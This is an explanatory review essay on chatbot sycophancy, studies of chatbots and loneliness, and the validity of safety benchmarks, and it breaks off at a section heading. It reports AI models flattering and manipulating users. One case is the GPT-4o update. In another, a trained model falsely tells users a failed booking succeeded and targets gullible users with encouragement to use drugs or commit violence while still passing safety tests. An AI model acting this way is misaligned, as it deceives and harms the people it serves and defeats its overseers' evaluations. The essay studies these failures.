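The best-known case is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

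Besides the new reward signal based on users' ratings, the update included newer data and better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the launch process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

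OpenAI is the only source for these facts, but they concern its own procedures and mostly reflect badly on it. It is less certain about the cause. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse. It had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

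An invented example shows how a new signal could have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 0.5 lower on users' ratings. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply earns 0.06 more. If they make up 30%, the flattering reply earns 0.01 more, even though the scores on both signals are the same as before.

To test this explanation, OpenAI would have had to train a copy of the model without the ratings and compare the two, but it reports no such comparison in its account. The incident is therefore strong evidence that a sycophantic model can pass tests based on approval, but weaker evidence that approval ratings made it sycophantic.

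OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give testers' impressions more weight, and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even when the A/B results looked good. Most of these promises concern which model OpenAI releases. They could keep another sycophantic model from reaching the public, but the ratings could still reward sycophancy during training.

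### How a model can learn whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models acting as users. After each round, they collected new ratings of the updated model and used them in the next round.

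The model behaved almost entirely safely at first, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users said they were tempted.

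Williams and colleagues then made only some of the simulated therapy users reward such encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged them while treating almost everyone else appropriately.

An A/B test could easily miss this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that susceptible users are 2% of all users, and that they give a thumbs-up to 90% of harmful replies and 30% of good ones. A model that gave harmful replies only to these users would raise its overall approval rate by just 1.2 percentage points, which the company would see as a small gain in popularity.

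The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data reduced the harm more, though in some cases the trained model learned subtler manipulation.

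These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the model was small and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated ratings are not typical of real ones, and argue only that a small minority of people might rate replies this way. The experiment shows that a model can learn to identify such people if they exist and are recognizable, but not how many there are.

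### Better ratings for replies that take the user's side

Experiments suggest that many people reward agreement, at least when they ask about their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

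People who talked to the endorsing version felt more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies more highly, trusted it more, and gave a 13% higher rating for how likely they were to use it again.

The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves as a person whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI system and not a human, but it influenced them just as much.

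The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic, so Cheng and colleagues cannot show that the endorsing chatbot left people worse off than no chatbot. In the live chats, some participants may also have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured participants' intentions but did not check whether anyone made up with a friend.

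Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group that received no advice, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,510 people a selection from 30 economic decisions, such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary version was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet the gap between the choices of people leaning in opposite directions shrank by about a fifth, when it should have grown if they had taken this support at face value. People also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

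Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to widen. The most likely explanation is that even a sycophantic chatbot gives users useful facts and some opposing arguments, and that people who are used to flattery discount it. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, so that 77% of the considerations it gave supported the user, the benefit disappeared. Users also found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

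Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the sycophantic chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that they slightly preferred the less sycophantic one. But Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval in personal quarrels, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable chatbot with a fawning one, mostly on questions about money. People may like agreement only up to a point, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current chatbots may already be close to that point. If so, training on approval might make chatbots moderately sycophantic but no worse. However, the GPT-4o update went well past what OpenAI thought acceptable, and its A/B test still didn't reveal the problem.

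### Approval before and after people see the consequences

Records of real conversations show how users rate harmful replies outside an experiment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that a conversation would do any of three things:

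- **Distort the user's view of reality**, for example by confirming a delusion about government surveillance.
- **Replace the user's value judgements**, for example by declaring a partner "toxic" when the user asks for a verdict.
- **Take over decisions or actions that express the user's values**, for example by writing every message in a romance, which the user then sends unchanged.

They measured potential because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone went on to believe or do. Asking for a verdict or a script isn't necessarily harmful, since the answer may match the person's own values.

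Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and the other two severe forms were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The automated ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so the rates are approximate. At that rate of severe cases, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

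Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, and this held across topics.

Some of the rated conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, then come back to say that it didn't sound like them and they wished they hadn't sent it. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values in this way, but it was still above average when they had adopted a false belief.

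Ratings therefore seem to fall once people can see that a reply has hurt them, as one would expect if the timing of the rating is part of the problem. The follow-up questions that Anderson and colleagues propose could identify messages that people regret sending, but they would probably miss many false beliefs, because a person who still thinks the chatbot uncovered a conspiracy has no reason to give it a low rating. To find those beliefs, a company would need someone other than the user to check what the chatbot said.

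The link between approval and risk is a correlation, and Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them more. People who want agreement may give high ratings whenever they get it, and in most of the conversations with disempowerment potential, users had asked for validation, a verdict or a script. Sharma and colleagues accept that these requests may reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. A defender of revealed preference would say that some people want to hand over certain decisions and are entitled to do so.

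### Whether approval is the main cause

A chatbot that agrees with a correct statement deserves a good rating, so a general preference for agreement is not in itself a problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human judgements about pairs of replies. They calculated how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one, and the table gives the difference in percentage points.

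| Who judged the replies | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Real users of a public comparison site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement. Real users, the group most like people pressing a thumbs-up button, are the exception. They favoured agreement most strongly when someone had made an unsound moral or interpersonal claim. Their preference was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high as when they were low, whereas the paid workers' preference was much weaker at high stakes. This fits the idea that people judge flattery less well when it is aimed at them. The collections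 also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the replies, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

A developer can choose whose judgements a reward model learns from. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to choose among the answers. Choosing from more answers did not much change the share of disempowering replies. Unlike users' raw ratings, the reward model did not strongly favour disempowering replies, but it did not reduce them much either, even when better answers were available.

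Automated graders can cause the same problem without any users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small model with graders whose instructions stressed them. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that downplayed those values.

Sycophancy can also appear before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, or avoided challenging them about their behaviour. Once the models had learned from example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as after preference training. In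 OLMo 3, the score for social sycophancy rose from 53% to 84% by the end of the example stage, and preference training added another 4 points. Across the three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

This is good evidence that training on preferences was not the main source of sycophancy in those models. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT in April 2025, because Yang and colleagues studied preference training on fixed sets of comparisons, not on thumbs-up ratings from a product's users. Users' approval could also influence the example answers indirectly. OpenAI says that existing models write some of the ideal responses it trains on, and a model that became sycophantic through ratings could write sycophantic examples. Still, removing users' ratings from training would probably not eliminate sycophancy.

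### Whether chatbots have become less sycophantic

Developers can reduce sycophancy when they target it directly. In spring 2026, Anthropic measured sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, using an automatic classifier for whether the model pushed back, held its position and kept its praise in proportion. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). It then added training data on relationship guidance for its next models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, had half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on that topic, and also improved on others. These figures come from the company that trained the models, and they can't be compared with rates for ChatGPT or Gemini unless the same classifier is run on those too.

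Broader measurements do not show a steady decline in sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, so the newest generation was no better than the oldest. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models available in September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance had shown no significant trend since 2024.

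That comparison tests only the first reply to questions about economic decisions, so it could miss progress on more dangerous behaviour, such as confirming a delusion. Sharma and colleagues measured something closer to that behaviour, disempowerment potential, in Claude conversations that users had rated. The share of conversations where it was moderate or severe rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the rise came from changes in the models or in who was using and rating Claude.

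Testing a chatbot with its memory switched off may also understate how sycophantic it is with regular users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the user's message, much as a chatbot with memory might receive one. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. This result supports OpenAI's suspicion in 2025 that memory sometimes made ChatGPT more sycophantic.

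## Does using chatbots leave people better off?

Someone who approves of a chatbot's replies may still be worse off for using it, so researchers need to measure how people's lives change with use. Most have looked at loneliness, mood and time spent with others, because many people use chatbots for company. The French research centre CRÉDOC (2026) found in a January survey that 23% of people under 40 relied on AI for psychological support or had an AI friend or romantic partner.

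People who keep returning to a chatbot should benefit from it and be worse off without it, if revealed preference is a good guide to welfare. But if chatbots appeal mainly to impulse, people will keep returning to conversations that do them little good.

### Why surveys of users mislead

CRÉDOC also found that emotional relationships with AI were more common among people who felt distressed or lonely. This could happen even if chatbots helped everyone who used them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people score 7 out of 10 for loneliness and 800 score 3. Half of the lonelier group and a tenth of the others use a chatbot, which lowers each user's score by 0.2. Users then average 5.0 and non-users 3.5, so the chatbot would look harmful in a survey.

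A study of people who confide in companion chatbots has this problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026). The approximately 12% who said they used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (β = −0.48).

Confiding in the chatbot was associated with lower well-being among people who wanted companionship (+0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30), but with slightly higher well-being among those who used it mainly for other purposes (+0.08). Heavy use had almost no association with well-being among companionship users (−0.01) and was associated with higher well-being among the others (+0.30). However, the scale for heavy use partly measures attitudes. Stanford University (2026) notes that people who used chatbots intensely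 and felt proud of it, or found it meaningful, scored well.

The result for confiding was statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship users by their stated purpose, but not when they used people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot. Confiding may lower well-being, but low well-being may also lead people to confide, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Of the conversations in which people disclosed most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts, and people in that state would report low well-being whether or not they had told a chatbot about it. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests a causal effect that a single survey can't establish.

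Following people over time gives slightly better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year and found that sustained social use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because those users saw other people less in person. But only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Even with complete answers, a link between chatbot use and lower well-being could have another cause, such as a divorce that leads someone both to talk to a chatbot more and to see friends less. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning chatbot use at random.

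### Relief after a conversation

Some of the clearest evidence of benefit comes from short experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after talking to a companion chatbot. Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. Participants underestimated how much it would help.

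Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that a helpful, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness the most after a single 15-minute conversation. A helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. De Freitas and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to people feeling heard.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* includes a study in which people talked to an AI companion every day for a week. The 2024 working paper reports that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", while the abstract of the published version refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". The later wording is narrower, since a person could feel better after every conversation and be just as lonely the next morning. A hedonist would still count each of those better moments, and brief relief is a real benefit to someone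 awake at night with nobody to call.

Longer trials of companionship have had mixed results. Psychologists at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-term students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The comparison somewhat favoured the human partners, because the students had met them briefly in person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether the chatbot remembered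 earlier conversations.

That review also describes a more favourable six-week study, in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who weren't. A product designed to improve well-being may do more good than one designed to be a friend. According to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), nearly 1,000 older adults in New York used a chatbot in a pilot programme that reported a fall in loneliness. Older people who live alone may have more to gain than students surrounded by potential friends, but loneliness can also fall over time for other reasons.

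### Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker, for instance, may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. A company can't tell from engagement data which of the two is bringing people back.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether liking and wanting separate when a chatbot tries to form a relationship with its user. They found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing emotions and showing interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern as the model wrote, they produced five versions of the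 model, ranging from cold and formal (−1) to extremely warm (+1).

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial, in points out of 100.

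| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it, first session | +11 |
| How engaging people found it, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful people found it, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warmer versions' engagement advantage shrank as people gradually tired of them and came to like the colder versions more than they had at first. Sadness at the end of conversations, the main measure of attachment, rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People also felt less understood as the month went on, especially by the warmer versions.

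If a developer compared these versions in single conversations, the warmer ones' advantage in engagement would therefore look almost three times as large as it was a month later. Developers often train on approval ratings collected in brief exchanges, so they are likely to overestimate the advantage in this way. The most appealing warmth setting was about +0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, so a company that increased warmth to get better ratings would probably have succeeded for a while.

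The warmer versions did not improve people's health. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05), and +0.04 on a measure of loneliness and social connection (−0.02 to +0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects. People did feel slightly better straight after talking to a warm version than a cold one, but this advantage also faded over the month.

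Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure alone isn't alarming, because about a quarter of people would show this pattern if liking and wanting each rose or fell at random. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative, because participants were randomly assigned to them. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. When people also had emotional conversations instead of political ones, there was about one more for every 11.

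Sadness at losing something is also an imperfect measure of unhealthy wanting, since people are sad when a good evening class ends. Kirk and colleagues therefore let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Participants in the month-long trial had twice the odds of doing so as those in the single-conversation trial, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a warm version of the chatbot than to a cold one.

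### Chatbots compared with ordinary life

Everyone in the month-long trial used a chatbot, so its main comparisons can't show whether people would have been better off without one. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) tested this more directly in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They asked a random half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual.

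The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often. Yet they enjoyed the conversations, according to Osmonbekov, so their ratings of them would have given the opposite impression.

A trial this large could detect an average effect of about 0.05 standard deviations, so these effects may be real but small. The instructions might also explain part of the result, because being asked to discuss personal matters with a machine every day could remind people that they were not discussing them with a friend. A control group that kept a personal diary for 28 days would help separate this from the effect of the AI. In the student trial, which did have a journal group, the chatbot did no better than writing a sentence a day.

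OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran an earlier month-long trial, published in March 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

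The first version of the paper reported that people using voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people using text, after adjusting for time spent. But the assigned mode affected how long people used the chatbot, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the assignment changed can undo the benefit of random assignment. A revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

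People who chose to use the chatbot more, whatever condition they were assigned to, ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users who had started at the same level. Although the trial was randomised, this correlation has the same weakness as one from a survey, because someone whose month was going badly might have talked to ChatGPT more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did time spent with other people. Fang and colleagues could not rule out causes such as holidays or the time of year, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot.

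### Two weeks without AI assistants

Trials that give people a chatbot to talk to are weak evidence about people who already use one for work and errands. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such people in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

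About 84% of participants named productivity as their most frequent use of AI, and only about 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Loneliness still fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. In a survey two weeks after the trial, when people were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations in the same direction.

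The fourteen-day group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support. The average increase in time spent socialising was not statistically significant, but the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. Time spent working did not differ significantly.

These effects are small. If loneliness follows a bell curve, a random member of the fourteen-day group would be less lonely than a random member of the one-day group about 53% of the time at −0.10 and 55% at −0.16, compared with 50% if giving up AI had no effect. The later figure does not show that the benefit grew, because only 442 people answered that survey and the researchers analysed it differently. It also does not show that the effect lasted after a full return to AI, because the fourteen-day group still reported using AI less. However, logs from people who shared them showed no significant difference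 in use between the groups.

Participants' comments suggest how giving up a practical tool could affect loneliness. About 8% of responses from the fourteen-day group described asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Another 19% described seeking more contact in general, while 42% reported little or no change. The effect was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but did not depend on their usual daily use. This pattern fits better with the idea that long-standing users have got out of the habit of asking other people than with the idea that AI simply uses up time they would have spent with friends.

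The trial could not be blind, since participants knew whether they had given up AI. Some may have treated the two weeks as a detox and made a point of seeing friends, or reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. The lack of any significant effect on mood or broader well-being makes it somewhat less likely that they were trying to please the researchers, because they would probably have reported feeling happier too. In a stronger test, the control group would give up something else for two weeks, such as online news.

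The groups also differed in ways the researchers had not intended. In the fourteen-day group, 86% finished the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after weighting the answers to correct for this, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. The fourteen-day group could also earn an $80 bonus, while the others could earn only $5.71.

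The trial excluded people who would not give up AI for $40 a week. These may be the people who benefit from it most, so the results could make giving up AI look better than it is. But among the regular users who took part, the measures of loneliness, mood and well-being did not support the prediction that they would be worse off without AI.

### Practical help and other missing outcomes

Those measures leave out most of what people use AI assistants for. Zhao and colleagues recorded how long participants worked, but not how much they achieved or how well. Someone without AI might work the same hours and finish half as many tasks. Zhao and colleagues cite productivity experiments as evidence of AI's benefits, and they don't recommend giving up AI altogether. Kirk and colleagues asked people how helpful a conversation was, but did not check whether advice about a landlord or a medical appointment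 was right.

How much this omission matters depends partly on what welfare is. A hedonist would see little gain from the two weeks without AI, because mood did not improve, and would want to know about the extra drudgery. Someone who considers friendship good in itself would value the extra time with people even if it felt no better. On the informed-preference view, participants would have to weigh the added company against the lost help, and none of the trials asked them to do this afterwards.

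The trials also provide little evidence about rare but serious harm. In OpenAI's analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have about a 37% chance of including nobody it harmed. Even if the trial did include someone who was harmed, the average result would barely change. The trials also studied only adults, for about a month at most, so they reveal little about teenagers or about skills that people might lose over years.

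Nobody measured the effect on other people either. When a participant calls a brother for a recipe instead of asking ChatGPT, the brother may be glad of the company or annoyed at the interruption, but the results would not show his reaction.

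## Do safety scores measure safety?

A month-long trial is too slow for a company that wants to release a model next week, so developers rely on safety benchmarks, which are sets of test prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. The score is often the percentage of harmful requests that a model refused. Companies cite these scores when they release models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them by standardised methods.

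If a safety score has construct validity, different tests of the same harm should rank the same models as safer, the score should reflect a single tendency, and a higher score should mean less harm to people. Researchers checked the first two conditions in 2026, but there is much less evidence connecting scores to harm.

### From a concept of harm to one number

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot would help someone stalk a former partner. The developer has to define the harm, perhaps as an invasion of privacy, and write prompts that represent it, such as a request for ways to find a person's home address. A second model usually labels each reply safe or unsafe, and the developer reports the percentage labeled safe.

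Any step in this process can make the score a less accurate measure of safety. A stalker and a lawyer delivering court papers may ask for an address in the same words, so a definition of safety that ignores who is asking will misclassify one of the requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 38% tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as approximate.

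Test prompts can also differ from real use. In the review, 68% of the benchmarks (143) relied on single-turn exchanges, in which the model answers one message and the test ends. A stalker could ask which gyms are near an address, then when the evening classes finish, then where people usually park, and each question would look harmless on its own. Most benchmarks (81%) also tested only for dangers their designers had already identified.

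The judge also introduces errors. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a study in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A judge that mistakes an apology for a refusal will give a good score to a model that apologises and then explains how to track a phone.

Finally, 79% of the benchmarks measured safety only as a pass rate. A reply that names a type of tracking device and one that explains where to hide it on a car would each count as one failure. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues add that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to actual harm to people.

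### The same replies under different judges

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much these choices matter. They took five benchmarks whose categories of harm all come from AI companies' usage policies, and separated each one's prompts from its scoring method, which includes the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling a reply unsafe. They tested all 25 combinations of prompt set and scoring method on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, so every scoring method was applied to the same replies.

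The table shows the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scoring method | What makes a reply unsafe | Replies judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It is specific and convincing, and does not refuse | 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It largely complies with a request that breaks policy | 29% |
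| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | 12% |

The same set of replies scored as either 3% or 88% safe, depending on the scoring method. Across the whole experiment, changing the scoring method typically moved the results by 15.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for changing the prompts. The scoring method had the larger effect in only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

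A buyer choosing between models only needs to know their order, and a strict judge and a lenient one could still agree on that. They did agree at the extremes: Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models whose makers had removed their tendency to refuse were always among the four least safe. In the middle, the order depended heavily on the test, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine places in a ranking of 13.

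Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. Their rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, a model's privacy ranking had an average correlation of 0.69 with its rankings for other harms. A model's hate-speech score on one benchmark could therefore predict its privacy score on that benchmark better than its privacy score on another benchmark could. Many disputed replies discussed a harm without giving instructions for it, for example by explaining how a data breach exposes private information.

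This analysis of categories was exploratory, and the 13 models were mostly small and far behind the leading ones. But it identifies a weakness in rules that require developers to test for safety without specifying what counts as valid evidence. Under such rules, a developer can choose whichever combination of prompts, judge and threshold makes its model look safest.

### Whether a refusal test measures one thing

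A developer who fixed the judge and the prompts could still be measuring several things at once. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests in the results of HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford. Four of the leaderboard's five datasets seemed to test for this. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every prompt, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%, so the results barely distinguished one model from another. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%.

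The researchers analysed 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench prompts with item response theory, which exam boards use to separate the ability of candidates from the difficulty of questions. In its simplest form here,

P(model passes prompt) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates models with different tendencies. If one tendency explains the results, a single θ for each model should predict them about as well as several would.

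Three θ values per model predicted the results better than one. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and used competing versions of the formula to predict them. The best version with one θ per model gave the actual results an average probability of about 72%. A version with three gave them about 77%, and it predicted them better in all five repetitions. Its three θ values represented tendencies on direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

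Copyright prompts account for much of the difference. According to Stewart and colleagues, whether a model can recite a song depends mainly on whether it memorised the lyrics and has little to do with recognising danger. When they removed the copyright prompts, separating direct requests from scenarios still improved the predictions, but only from about 74.6% to 75.7%.

Two models can therefore earn the same score in very different ways. In an invented test with 200 direct requests, 100 scenarios and 100 copyright prompts, each of these models passes 70%:

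| Model | Direct requests refused | Scenarios refused | Copyright prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 of 200 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| B | 140 of 200 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

A music publisher might reasonably prefer B, while a school would be much better off with A, but neither can tell from the total which to choose.

Combining different behaviours in one score can also distort comparisons between companies. Among models with similar overall refusal ability, those from OpenAI and Anthropic passed 13 of the prompts at different rates. When the researchers matched models separately within each of the three types of request, only one prompt still showed a difference. They had only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, so they may have missed some real differences. Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can still rank overall safety, much as an average exam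 mark can rank pupils, but they object to treating it as a measure of one trait.

### Scores that rise with capability

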